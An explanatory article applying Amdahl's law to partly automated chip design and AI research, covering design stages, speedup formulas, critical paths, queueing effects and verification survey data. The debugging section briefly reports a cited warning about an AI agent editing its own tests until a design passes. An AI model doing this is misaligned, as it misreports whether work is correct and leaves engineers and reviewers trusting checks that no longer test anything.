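# Amdahl's law applied to partly automated chip design and AI research

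## What are the stages of chip design, and what does Amdahl's law say about them?

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer architecture for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. The unchanged part limits the overall speedup, however fast the rest becomes. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 against one particular kind of parallel machine. The arithmetic works for any job whose time divides into parts, so people now apply it to projects as well as programs.

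Chip design has long been a test of Amdahl's law. Since the 1980s, electronic design automation (EDA) software has taken over much of the work of turning a design into a layout that a factory can manufacture. Engineers still decide what the chip should do, look for its faults and judge when it is ready, and the factory then needs time to make it. AI research could come to divide in a similar way, with AI systems doing some of the work much faster while the rest keeps its old pace. The chip industry has some forty years of experience with how much this kind of partial automation speeds up the whole process.

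### One chip project in order

Chip designers write down the same design intent several times, each time in more detail. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), a survey of language models in chip design, describes this as a staged refinement process whose central difficulty is keeping all the versions consistent in meaning.

Chip design begins with the architecture. Planners and architects start from a market need and from limits on power, area and cost. They simulate alternatives and produce a block diagram that shows which processing units the chip has, how much memory is beside them and how wide the connections are. The specification turns that plan into written requirements, usually documents, slides and notes that state functions, performance targets and assumptions. In practice the two stages overlap, and people do most of the work in both.

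Design engineers then turn the specification into RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what data moves between which registers in each clock cycle and what logic acts on it. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in most large modern chips is custom work, and that the rest consists of reused or licensed blocks such as processor cores and memory controllers.

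Functional verification checks, before manufacture, whether the design does what its designers intended. It takes the RTL and the specification as inputs and produces bug reports and, eventually, a record of what the tests have covered. Verification engineers build a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated copy of the design and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. The simulator can generate millions of random inputs within limits that the engineers set. For selected blocks, a formal tool also proves that a property holds for every possible input, but an engineer has to state the property. According to Wong and colleagues, 90 percent of the test cases go quickly, but the last 10 percent can take weeks of specially written tests. When the team has met its coverage goals and no serious bug remains open, it freezes the RTL.

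The stages from here on are more automated. Logic synthesis automatically translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The synthesis tool reads the RTL, the engineers' limits on timing, area and power, and a catalogue of ready-made gates for the chosen factory process. A separate program then proves that the RTL and the netlist compute the same function, a step called equivalence checking.

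Placement and routing turn the netlist into a layout. Engineers decide the floorplan, which assigns each large block to a region of the chip, and software positions millions of gates and runs wires between them through a stack of metal layers. The first layout is rarely fast enough. At 5 GHz, even the slowest signal must arrive within 0.2 nanoseconds, or the chip computes incorrect results. Timing closure means revising the layout repeatedly until every signal arrives within the clock period. The tools resize gates and insert buffers, and engineers intervene where that fails.

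At sign-off, programs test the finished layout against the factory's geometric rules (the manuals can exceed 1,000 pages), compare it with the netlist, and check timing and power under a range of conditions. The people responsible then decide whether the results are good enough to manufacture the chip. If they are, they release the layout file to the factory. Engineers call this tape-out because the file used to travel on magnetic tape.

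The factory makes masks from the file, uses them to pattern silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps, and sends back chips. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in one passage and three to four months for fabrication in another. The next stage is bring-up, in which engineers power, test and debug the packaged chips for the first time. This produces a list of faults, some workarounds in the chip's built-in software, and a decision either to start production or to order a respin, a further round of manufacture with the faults corrected.

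In real projects, these stages repeat and overlap. A fault found in verification can force engineers to revise the architecture, and a signal that misses its timing requirement can send them back to the RTL. Software teams start work on emulators, hardware that imitates the unfinished chip, long before the chip itself is made. *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting the quality of a design from its code, notes that engineers often repeat placement and routing many times. A stage's share of the project therefore has to include every repetition.

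### What Amdahl argued in 1967

IBM asked Amdahl to speak at a computer conference in Atlantic City in April 1967 and compare a very fast single processor with the Illiac IV, a planned machine in which one control unit would drive many arithmetic units at once. In the published paper, *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", a fraction that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra arithmetic units would not speed it up. A dedicated machine might cut it by a factor of two, but Amdahl thought a factor of three highly improbable.

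If a job takes 100 units of time and 40 of them are housekeeping, halving the housekeeping leaves 20. Even if a separate processor does the housekeeping while arbitrarily fast arithmetic units work on the problem, the job still takes at least 20 units of time, so it can run at most five times faster. Cutting the housekeeping to a third leaves about 13 units and raises the maximum speedup to about 7.5 times. Amdahl gave the range for this maximum as five to seven.

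The 60 units of real computation need to run only three or four times as fast as the housekeeping to keep up with it, and any arithmetic speed beyond that goes unused. Amdahl thought effort on parallel hardware was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much. He estimated that irregular problems, with awkward boundaries and uneven materials, would slow the parallel machine by another factor of roughly three to ten.

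Amdahl's 1967 paper contains no equation. The formula was on his slides, which he did not keep. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), he reconstructed it as the whole workload divided by the sum of the sequential part and one sixteenth of the parallel part. He used sixteen because he remembered 16 arithmetic units, but HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl: A Personal Tribute* (2015) gives 64 processors, and the comparison machine in the 1967 paper has 32. The choice of number has little effect on the result. If 35 percent of the work is sequential, which is close to the middle of the range Amdahl thought probable, 16 units give a gain of 2.56, 32 give 2.70, 64 give 2.78, and an unlimited number would give 2.86.

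HPCwire traces the name "Amdahl's law" to a RAND report that Willis Ware wrote three years after Amdahl's talk. Amdahl never called the formula a law and regarded it as an upper limit for one type of machine. Other people, including chip designers, have extended it to engineering projects. *Design Conductor* (2026), a report on an AI agent that designs a processor, argues that such agents must handle the whole process, through to a finished layout file, to "avoid falling prey to Amdahl's law".

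### The formula and its ceiling

Let the original project take one unit of time. Call *f* the automated share, the fraction of the original project time that falls in the stages automation speeds up. Call *s* the stage speedup, how many times faster those stages become. The untouched stages still take 1 − *f*. The automated stages used to take *f* and now take *f*/*s*. The new project time is the sum of the two, (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, which Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, calls the normalized time. The end-to-end speedup *S*, how many times faster the whole project becomes from first idea to accepted result, is the old time divided by the new:

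*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − *f*). The serial floor is the time the project would still take if every automated stage took no time. With an automated share of one half, a project can never run more than twice as fast. With a share of nine tenths, the limit is ten times as fast, but *S* approaches it slowly. A stage speedup of nine makes the whole project five times as fast, and any further stage speedup can at most double that.

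Real stages do not all speed up equally. For *n* stages, each with its own share and its own stage speedup, the same reasoning gives

*S* = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ/*s*ₙ)

where the shares add up to one. An untouched stage has *s* = 1. A stage that becomes slower, perhaps because machine-written code needs more checking, has an *s* below 1 and drags the total down. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) divides chip projects in this way and describes the result as a sensitivity model, a means of seeing how the answer moves with the assumptions. Both versions of the formula assume that the stages run one after another and that the work itself stays the same.

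### An invented project of 100 weeks

The figures below are invented for illustration and describe no real chip. "Physical design" here covers everything from logic synthesis to tape-out.

| Stage | Original weeks | RTL and physical design 10 times faster | Verification 10 times faster as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and specification | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| RTL | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Verification and debugging | 35 | 35 | 3.5 |
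| Physical design | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fabrication | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bring-up | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| **Total** | **100** | **77.5** | **46** |
| End-to-end speedup | 1 | 1.29 | 2.17 |
| Ceiling for that automated share | – | 1.33 | 2.5 |

Making two whole stages ten times faster saves only 22.5 weeks of the 100-week schedule, because those stages account for just 25 percent of it. The other 75 weeks remain however fast the two stages become. Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster would save only another 2.25 weeks, less than the 3.5 weeks saved by shortening verification by a tenth.

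Speeding up verification tenfold as well raises the automated share to 60 percent and shortens the project to 46 weeks. This gain is far larger than the first because verification was the longest stage. Verification took 35 percent of the original schedule and 45 percent after the first round of automation, but takes under 8 percent after the second. The three stages that were not automated now fill 40 of the 46 weeks. Architecture and specification take as long as before, but their share of the schedule has risen from 15 percent to 33 percent. This shift of the limiting stage from one kind of work to another is called bottleneck migration.

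The speedup also depends on where the project ends. If it ends at tape-out, fabrication and bring-up no longer count, and the same tenfold speedups cut 75 weeks to 21. The end-to-end speedup is then 3.57 instead of 2.17, even though the tools are no better. *Between Spark and Silicon* similarly sets the manufacturing share at zero for reusable design blocks, because the product is an accepted design change. If the project includes fabrication and bring-up, those stages still take 25 weeks, so the speedup could not exceed four even if an agent did everything up to tape-out instantly.

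These results all depend on each stage's share of the total time, which is easy to get wrong. For example, Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70 percent of project effort, but effort is measured in hours worked by all the engineers, while the formula uses calendar time.

The formula is correct as arithmetic, but the conclusions people draw from it about real projects can be wrong. They conclude that automating some stages yields a bounded gain and that the remaining stages come to dominate the schedule. But automation might also shorten the remaining stages or make them unnecessary, in which case the bound computed from the stages' original shares of the schedule would be too low. It might instead add work to those stages, and then even the modest gains in the table would be too high.

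## When does the bound hold for a real project?

The computer scientist Fred Brooks applied Amdahl's arithmetic to programming projects in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), dividing the work of building software into essential and accidental tasks. The essential tasks are deciding exactly what the program must do and working out the data, relationships and algorithms. The accidental tasks, by which he meant incidental ones, are expressing that design in a programming language and fitting it to a real machine. Brooks argued that cutting the accidental tasks to zero cannot make programmers ten times as productive unless those tasks take more than nine tenths of all effort.

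Most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain. By the same arithmetic, the work those languages removed must have taken at least four fifths of the effort. Brooks thought most of this kind of work was already gone. In a 1995 chapter, *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, he put the remaining accidental share at about half or less, which would allow at most a doubling. He called this an opinion on a factual question that measurement could settle.

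He predicted only that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. He expected many developments together to bring that gain, though by 1995 even that seemed too optimistic to him.

Brooks's conclusion follows if his shares are right and the formula's assumptions hold. The formula assumes that the stages run in sequence, that the amount of work and the shares stay fixed, and that speeding up one stage doesn't affect the others. Real projects break all of these assumptions, and sometimes benefit from doing so.

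### Stages that overlap

Suppose a chip team spends 10 weeks on architecture and RTL. One group then verifies the design for 30 weeks while another spends 20 weeks on the layout, and both must finish before a 5-week sign-off. The project contains 65 weeks of work but takes 45 because verification and layout overlap. If software makes the layout ten times faster, the project still takes 45 weeks, since the layout was already finished ten weeks before verification. Applying the serial formula to the 65 weeks would give an end-to-end speedup of 1.38.

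The critical path, the longest chain of dependent jobs, sets a project's finishing date. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) described a method for finding it that they had developed for engineering projects at the chemical company du Pont. Planners draw each job as an arrow and compute the earliest moment it can start and the latest moment it can end without delaying the project. If that window is exactly as long as the job, the job is critical, and any delay to it delays the whole project. If the window is longer, the job has slack, as with the layout above, which has ten weeks of slack.

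Speeding up a critical job helps only until another chain of jobs becomes the longest. Making verification ten times faster cuts it from 30 weeks to 3, but the layout, which runs in parallel, still takes 20. The project therefore takes 35 weeks instead of 45, a speedup of 1.29. A planner who applied Amdahl's law with verification as 30 of the 45 weeks would have expected 2.5. The project reaches that speedup only if the layout also shrinks to three weeks or less.

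Overlap can also produce gains that the formula rules out. If the team did the layout after verification, the project would take 65 weeks. Doing the two side by side makes the project 1.44 times as fast without speeding up any stage. Automation may allow this kind of overlap, for instance by producing an early version that the next group can start on.

In research it is harder to know which job is critical. Kelley and Walker had no satisfactory measure for jobs of uncertain length. If verification takes 15 weeks in half of all projects and 45 in the other half, its average is still 30 weeks, but the layout is critical in the projects where verification takes 15. Making the layout ten times faster saves 2.5 weeks on average, whereas the calculation from averages showed no saving.

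### Loops

Brooks wrote the time for a task as the sum, over its components, of how often each one occurs multiplied by how long it takes. A timing-closure loop with ten passes, each needing a two-day tool run and one day of an engineer's work, takes 30 days. A tool that runs ten times faster saves 1.8 days on every pass, so the loop takes 12 days and runs 2.5 times as fast. A faster tool alone can speed up the loop by at most a factor of three, because the engineer's work still takes ten days.

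That ceiling assumes ten passes. If the new tool also produces a better first layout and the team needs only five passes, the loop takes 6 days, a fivefold speedup. If the engineers instead use the tool's speed to try more variants and make 25 passes, the loop takes 30 days, as it did before, though the layout may be better.

A faster tool can also shorten the human part of each pass. Brooks observed this when programmers moved from batch processing, in which they handed in a job and waited, to time-sharing, which let them use the computer interactively. While waiting for a batch job, they forgot details of their thinking and had to recover them afterwards. If the engineer in the example needs only half a day per pass because the problem is still fresh, the loop takes 7 days and runs 4.3 times as fast, above the supposed ceiling of three. Brooks thought the benefit ran out once the computer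 responded within about a tenth of a second, because people do not notice shorter delays.

### Work that grows

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The three programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. Their serial parts took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the running time on one processor, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200.

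The difference comes from the size of the problem. Gustafson observed that people with a faster machine rarely run the same problem on it. They use a finer grid or more time steps, so that the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part grows with the problem, while loading the program and reading and writing data take about as long as before.

Suppose a run takes 100 minutes on one processor, 10 of them serial. On ten processors the same problem takes 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, a speedup of 5.3. If the user enlarges the problem until the run takes 100 minutes again, the ten processors do 900 minutes' worth of parallel work in 90 minutes. One processor would need 910 minutes for the larger problem, so the speedup is 9.1. With *N* processors and a serial share *s′* of the time on the parallel machine, Gustafson's formula is

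scaled speedup = *N* + (1 − *N*) × *s′*

Gustafson's result is consistent with Amdahl's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that the two use different serial shares, because Gustafson measures his against the time on the parallel machine. In the example, the 10 serial minutes are 10 percent of the 100-minute run but 1.1 percent of the 910-minute job. Amdahl's formula with 1.1 percent also gives a speedup of 9.1.

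A project that uses its speedup to do more work in the same time does not finish earlier. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, treats the novel parts of a task, which need human thought, as the serial share. In its counterpart to Gustafson's law, a team uses AI agents to get through more routine problems in the same time, but the novel work does not speed up.

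Gustafson's result also requires the serial part to stay the same size, which is doubtful for engineering. In the invented 100-week chip project, tenfold faster RTL and physical design gave an end-to-end speedup of 1.29. If the team instead designs a chip that needs twice as much work in those two stages, and the other stages still take 75 weeks, the project takes 80 weeks rather than the 125 it would have taken with the old tools, a speedup of 1.56. If verification doubles too, the speedup is 1.39. If verification quadruples, the speedup is 1.24, lower than for the smaller chip. The quadrupling case is closer to Brooks's belief that the complexity of software grows much faster than its size because the parts interact.

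In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Luu objects that Brooks could count only the tasks people attempted in 1986, when poor tools kept them from even considering others. One of Luu's examples is a query over an enormous store of performance data that uses about a year of processor time and finishes in minutes. He estimates that under 1 percent of the work he dealt with there was essential, which would put the maximum speedup above 100-fold. This is one engineer's impression of his own job, and it mostly concerns new tasks, whereas Brooks's bound is about doing the same task faster.

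Luu's Windows 2000 example does bear on the bound. About 5,000 people built it, and they could merge at most 100 changes a day. Luu thinks better version control, better testing and faster machines could have sped them up tenfold. If he is right, Brooks's estimate of half was far too low for that project, but Luu did not measure it either.

### Stages that change each other's work

Brooks's 1995 chapter reports Capers Jones's argument that managers should aim for quality and let productivity follow. Jones, who studied software productivity, found that late and costly projects spent most of their extra time finding and repairing errors. If engineers in the 100-week project spend 12 weeks on the RTL instead of 10, and the cleaner code cuts verification and debugging from 35 weeks to 25, the project takes 92 weeks. It finishes sooner even though the engineers write the RTL more slowly and work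 no faster in any other stage. But Barry Boehm, a software engineer whom Brooks also cites, pointed out that productivity drops again when a team pursues extreme quality, as IBM did for the space shuttle.

Automating one stage can also lengthen another. If a generator writes the RTL in one week instead of ten but its code needs nine more weeks of debugging, the project saves no time.

A change to a design can also make earlier checks out of date. *Between Spark and Silicon*, by the independent researcher Zihao Wang, contains a cost model for this. Let *G* be the time to produce a change, *H* the time for coordination and review, and *V* the time to run every check. Λ is the fraction of that checking, weighted by cost, that the change invalidates. A generator that works *s* times faster divides *G* by *s*, and keeping records of which checks remain valid adds an overhead *O*. The new time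 is

*T* = *G*/*s* + *H* + *O* + Λ*V*

Wang sets *G* = 20, *H* = 10 and *V* = 70 in arbitrary units, so the original time is 100.

| Case | New time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Generator 20 times faster, all checks repeated | 81 | 1.23 |
| Same generator, a quarter of the checking repeated, overhead of 4 | 32.5 | 3.08 |
| Same generator and overhead, but the change invalidates every check | 85 | 1.18 |

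With an automated share of 20 percent, Amdahl's ceiling is 1.25. The second case far exceeds this because the checking is no longer fixed at 70 units. Most of the gain comes from reuse, which would give a speedup of 1.94 even with the old generator, while the faster generator alone would give 1.23. Record-keeping is worthwhile when *O* is smaller than (1 − Λ)*V*, the checking it saves, and the total savings over many changes also cover the effort of setting up the system.

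All these numbers are synthetic, and nobody yet knows how small Λ is for ordinary chip changes. The amount of edited code is a poor guide to Λ. A one-line change to a signal that feeds many parts of the chip can force engineers to redo much of the layout and its timing checks, while a rewritten arithmetic expression may leave the function intact. Reusing earlier checks is safe only if the records include everything each check depends on. If they miss a dependency, the team will accept a check that no longer applies.

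### Cheap candidates and expensive checks

A fast generator can produce more designs than engineers and tools can check. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives a simple condition for keeping up:

ρ = λ*q*E[*C*]/*m* < 1

λ is the number of candidates generated per day, *q* the fraction sent on to expensive checking, E[*C*] the average work per check and *m* the number of equally capable checkers. ρ is then the fraction of checking capacity in use. Four engineers who need two days per candidate can check two a day. If 1.5 candidates arrive each day, ρ is 0.75. If a faster generator doubles that to three, ρ is 1.5 and the backlog grows by one candidate every day. The team can restore the balance by filtering out half the candidates with a cheap test, provided the rest still go through the full check.

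Long queues form well before ρ reaches one. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts and repairs the errors that slip through. The average wait in this model is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 3 when the team is 75 percent busy and 19 when it is 95 percent busy. The wait also grows with the variability of the work, because one long task delays everything behind it.

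AI drafts can therefore reduce the average work per task and still lengthen the queue. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one every two hours on average, and a reviewer working by hand needs exactly one hour for each. With AI drafts, review takes half an hour, but one draft in twenty has a hidden error that later takes six more hours of work. Average work per task falls from 60 minutes to 48, but by Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the average wait rises from 30 minutes to 59. If the reviewer was already busy 95 percent of the time, the wait instead falls from 9.5 hours to about 4.7, because reducing the load on an overloaded team shortens the wait more than the added variability lengthens it.

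Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a rational reviewer with a long queue checks each draft less, because every minute spent on one delays all the others, and so more errors get through. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens, but it describes how a project can appear faster while leaving more errors to fix later.

### Which way the bound moves

A project can exceed Amdahl's ceiling when automation reduces the time added by stages that the formula treats as unchanged. This happens when a better result needs fewer passes or less debugging, when earlier checks stay valid, or when stages that used to wait for each other can overlap. A project falls short of the formula's prediction when the faster stage was not on the critical path, when another chain of stages soon becomes the critical path, or when the extra output requires more checking and rework. If the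 product also grows, the speedup can end up above the ceiling or below the prediction, depending on how fast the unautomated work grows with it.

Faster generation alone usually doesn't reduce checking and may add to it, so Amdahl's ceiling on speedup is then more likely to be too high than too low. To exceed that ceiling, a project also needs better output or faster checking.

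## Where does the time go, and which decisions do people still make?

Amdahl's ceiling depends on the share of project time each stage takes, and few published figures show this for chips. The best come from a survey of engineers that Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, runs with Wilson Research Group about every two years. The survey covers functional verification in some detail but the other stages much less.

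### The 2026 survey

The latest round, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, had 604 participants, of whom 320 work on chips with fixed logic (IC/ASIC projects) and 284 on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Participants reported that functional verification took an average of 49 percent of project time on IC/ASIC projects and 51 percent on FPGA projects. Most projects were behind schedule.

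The invented 100-week project is close to this average, since verification takes 35 of its 75 weeks before tape-out. If verification takes 49 percent of a project and the stages run one after another, instant verification would make the project at most 1.96 times as fast. Making every other stage instant instead would make it at most 2.04 times as fast. Both figures are rough because verification usually overlaps with RTL work and layout, so half of the project time may not be half of the critical path.

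Projects also vary widely around the average. In the 2012 round, some spent more than 80 percent of their time on verification, and others far less. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, explains in *Part 8*, a company blog post on the 2022 round, that projects with little verification mostly assemble already verified blocks, while those with a lot of it often contain many new blocks. Removing verification gives a speedup of at most 1.25 if it takes 20 percent of a project's time, and at most five if it takes 80 percent.

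Siemens EDA sells verification tools, so it benefits when customers see verification as a large problem. According to its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the company also designs the questions and analyses the answers, while Wilson Research Group carries out the survey. Participants report on their own projects. Many of the 2026 participants work on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, so the averages may not fit simpler chips.

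A change in recruitment also makes comparisons over time less reliable. From 2007 to 2022, the organisers recruited participants from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens EDA's training site. In 2024 they switched to a company that finds survey participants, and screened people for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) cautions against treating results from before and after the switch as measurements of the same population. Comparisons within each period are safer because the recurring questions kept their wording. However, the 2024 trend report described recruitment from industry lists, so the company's accounts of that round disagree.

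The switch makes the schedule results hard to interpret. In the 2022 round, 66 percent of IC/ASIC projects were behind schedule, according to Siemens EDA's *Part 12*. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster puts the figure at 75 percent for 2024, against about two thirds historically. Some of that increase may come from the different participants. Lateness also depends on the plan as much as on the work, since a project that takes 60 weeks is late only if its managers promised to finish sooner.

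### Half of the time or 70 percent of the effort

Engineers often repeat that verification takes 70 percent of a chip project, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70 percent of effort. Siemens EDA's *Part 5* (2013), a blog post on the 2012 round of the survey, says that no credible source supports the number. It argues that engineers asked directly how much effort verification takes would repeat the figure because so many articles open with it. The survey's organisers therefore look at several measures, including project time, team sizes and how engineers spend their days.

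Verification took an average of 49 percent of project time in 2007 and 56 percent in both 2010 and 2012. The average was 53 percent in 2018, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, and 49 percent in 2026. The trade site SemiWiki, summarising the 2022 survey, reported that verification had held at about 70 percent of total time since 2008, which contradicts Siemens EDA's published averages for 2010, 2012 and 2018.

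Seventy percent could still be about right for verification's share of working hours. In 2022, the average project had about as many verification engineers as design engineers at its peak, and the design engineers spent 49 percent of their own time on verification. A team with ten of each would therefore spend about 75 percent of its combined hours on verification, the equivalent of 14.9 people out of 20. On some processor projects, with five verification engineers for every design engineer, the same calculation gives 92 percent. The true shares are probably lower, because peak team sizes don't show how long each person stayed, and the calculation leaves out architects and software staff.

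Amdahl's formula uses calendar time, so about half the schedule is the better starting point for verification's share. Verification work could grow a lot without raising that share, because companies can hire more verification engineers. Siemens EDA reports that demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2 percent a year from 2007 to 2022, compared with 2.7 percent for design engineers.

Within verification, debugging takes the most time. EDACafe (2014) cites an earlier round in which verification engineers spent 36 percent of their time on it. For 2022, the share was probably 47 percent. SemiWiki gives that figure for test planning and 13 percent for debugging, but Siemens EDA's own text on that round puts debugging first, so SemiWiki probably swapped the two labels. If verification takes 49 percent of a project and debugging takes 36 to 47 percent of verification, debugging takes about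 18 to 23 percent of the project. Instant debugging would make the project only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This estimate treats hours as if they were calendar time and ignores the debugging that design engineers do.

### Borrowed figures from software

The survey doesn't divide the other half of the project into architecture, specification, layout and sign-off. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, studied how AI changes chip designers' work. They found no data on how chip designers divide their time comparable to what exists for software, so they used a 2019 Microsoft study of 5,928 software developers, done before AI coding tools were common.

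The developers spent 15 percent of their time on coding, 14 percent on fixing bugs, 8 percent on testing, 5 percent on reviewing code and 2 percent on documentation. Lee and colleagues treat these five tasks, which total 44 percent, as the part that AI can speed up. The other 56 percent includes meetings (15 percent), email (10 percent) and specification (4 percent). If the five tasks become ten times faster, the total time falls from 100 to 60.4 (56 + 4.4), a speedup of 1.66. Meetings then take 25 percent of the new total.

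The first row below is Lee and colleagues' case, and the others apply the same arithmetic to different choices of task.

| Tasks that become ten times faster | Share of working time | Speedup of all work | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five implementation tasks | 44% | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| The same tasks without bug fixing | 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Coding only | 15% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| The five tasks, meetings and email | 69% | 2.64 | 3.23 |

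The choice of tasks matters more than the factor of ten. Much of the gain in the first row depends on AI finding and fixing bugs as quickly as it writes code.

Lee and colleagues expect broadly similar trends in chip design. The Microsoft numbers may not apply there, though, because chip design engineers in the 2022 survey spent 49 percent of their time on verification, while the Microsoft developers spent 22 percent on testing and bug fixing. The two studies define these activities differently, but the gap is large. The Microsoft figures also measure working hours, not calendar time.

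### Architecture

EDA software took over the stages where a program can check the result, for instance by equivalence checking or by comparing the layout with the factory's geometric rules. Lee and colleagues point out that such checks can guide AI agents even where training examples are scarce. In architecture, specification, debugging and sign-off, at least part of the decision has no such check.

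Architects decide what to build and what to give up for it. Suppose they can put a standard buffered interface between two large blocks. It makes every chip 2 percent larger but lets engineers change one block without reverifying the other, which saves three weeks per revision. Over five revisions, that saves 15 weeks. If the company cancels the product after one version, the extra area is wasted. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes this kind of trade-off, in which a cleaner boundary immediately increases area or power use, or reduces speed, but its benefits come only over many revisions.

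A simulator can estimate the area and speed of each option, but the architects have to judge how many revisions the company will want, which programs customers will run in three years, and how much battery life is worth compared with speed. They also have no reference answer to check their choice against afterwards, because the company builds only one option and never finds out how the other would have sold.

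Feedback is also slow. Lee and colleagues note that a production chip can take several years and that its architecture constrains every later design decision. Architects in industry work mostly from confidential product specifications, so outsiders and AI models trained on public data have few examples to learn from.

But much of an architect's work is searching for good designs, which software can help with. Once people have chosen the test programs and how to weight power, area and speed, software can compare thousands of memory sizes and processor arrangements. Lee and colleagues think AI agents could find useful arrangements that engineers would miss. People would then mainly choose the goal, which may take far less time than architecture does now.

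### Specification

Whoever writes the specification decides what the chip must do in every situation that matters, including those nobody mentioned. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives the example of a request to change a circuit but "preserve throughput". This can mean that the circuit must move one item per clock cycle in steady flow, that the average rate must hold when items arrive in bursts, or that each item must get through within a set time even if the receiver sometimes pauses.

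These readings lead to different circuits. A circuit that loses one cycle after every pause meets the first requirement, but if the receiver pauses once every ten cycles, the circuit's average rate drops noticeably and it may fail the second. An engineer who knows the product may see at once which reading the customer needs, while a program given only the two words doesn't have enough information to choose between them.

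The same work has a longer example about a buffer between a sender and a receiver. The receiver signals when it can take another item, but in the old circuit that signal has to travel too far within one clock cycle. An engineer asks for an extra stage to break up the path. With the new stage, the signal that the receiver has stopped reaches the sender one cycle late, and the sender may already have sent another item. The circuit needs somewhere to store that item to avoid losing it.

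A test in which the receiver never pauses will not find this fault. If an AI assistant misunderstands the request and then writes both the circuit and the tests, the circuit can pass the tests even though both are wrong. Conversely, a test that compares the new circuit with the old one cycle by cycle will reject a correct buffer, because the new stage delays every item slightly, which the request allowed.

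A formal proof doesn't solve this problem. If someone has written down the requirement that the circuit never lose an item, and has correctly described how the sender and receiver behave, a proof can show that the circuit meets the requirement, but not that the requirement was the right one. SemiWiki's account of the 2022 survey lists changed specifications, incorrect specifications and design errors among the causes of the functional flaws that forced companies to manufacture a chip again.

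Software can still shorten the work. It can list the possible readings of an unclear sentence, find contradictions between requirements and flag cases that the document leaves out. Someone who knows what the product is for then has to resolve each issue, which may take a minute or require a discussion with the customer.

### Debugging

An engineer who debugs a failed test first has to decide what is wrong. Suppose a simulation outputs item 18 when the expected output is item 17. The RTL may have lost item 17, or the circuit may have correctly discarded it during a reset that the testbench didn't account for. The reference model may be based on an old version of the specification, or the specification may not define what happens to items in transit during a reset.

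Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the wrong repair can still make the test pass. *Between Spark and Silicon* warns in particular about an AI agent editing its own test until the design passes. Sometimes the test is faulty, but changing it also changes what the team accepts as correct, so the paper argues that someone should review test changes separately from design repairs.

Causes can also lie far from the place where the failure appears. The AI company ChipAgents describes a case at its customer Whalechip, whose engineers had only logs and indirect signals to explain why a new design failed. The problems included clocks that switched on and off incorrectly and a race in a memory controller, a fault in which the result depends on the order of closely spaced events. ChipAgents says its software found them, but nobody independent has confirmed its account of the time saved.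 The case still shows why debugging takes long, because an engineer who looks only at the block that produced the wrong value may never see the cause.

Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that the hardest failures increasingly arise between parts that passed their own checks. A block can be correct and the software can start up on an emulator, yet the finished product can fail when a real workload changes the chip's power use at a bad moment. Different teams often handle architecture, firmware (the software built into the chip) and power. Each team may rely on an assumption it never wrote down, and the teams may discover that their assumptions conflict only at bring-up.

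This also makes debugging hard to plan. Siemens EDA (2011) had already reported, in a blog post on the results of the 2010 round, that debugging time varies greatly from project to project. Managers therefore cannot rely on the last project to estimate the next.

Debugging is easier to check than architecture because an engineer can often test a proposed cause by changing the suspected part and rerunning the failing test. Software can use this partial check too. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that debugging is already among the leading uses of AI in verification.

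### Sign-off

At sign-off, the checking programs rarely report a perfect design. Lee and colleagues list the remaining judgments: whether the timing margins are reasonable, whether the team can waive a violation of the factory's rules, and whether the tests cover enough unusual cases.

Suppose the final reports show one violation in a corner of the layout and a few untested combinations of operating modes. The layout engineer has seen the same violation on an earlier chip, where it did no harm. Removing it would take two weeks and move wires that now meet their timing requirements. The verification lead thinks customers will never use the untested combinations. The manager must decide whether to release the layout now or wait.

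A program could work out the expected delay. If there is a 10 percent chance that the faults will require another round of manufacture, and another round takes 20 weeks, releasing now adds an average delay of two weeks, the same as waiting. The result depends on the 10 percent, which the engineers estimate from experience with the factory process and with earlier chips. Much of that experience has never been written down. Lee and colleagues warn that this knowledge can disappear when an engineer leaves and that an AI system cannot use it until someone records it.

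Companies could turn more of these judgments into rules, such as a list of violations that engineers may always waive. Lee and colleagues call writing such rules a substantial engineering challenge, because the rules often depend on one company's tools and methods. People would also still make part of the decision, but earlier, when they approve the rules.

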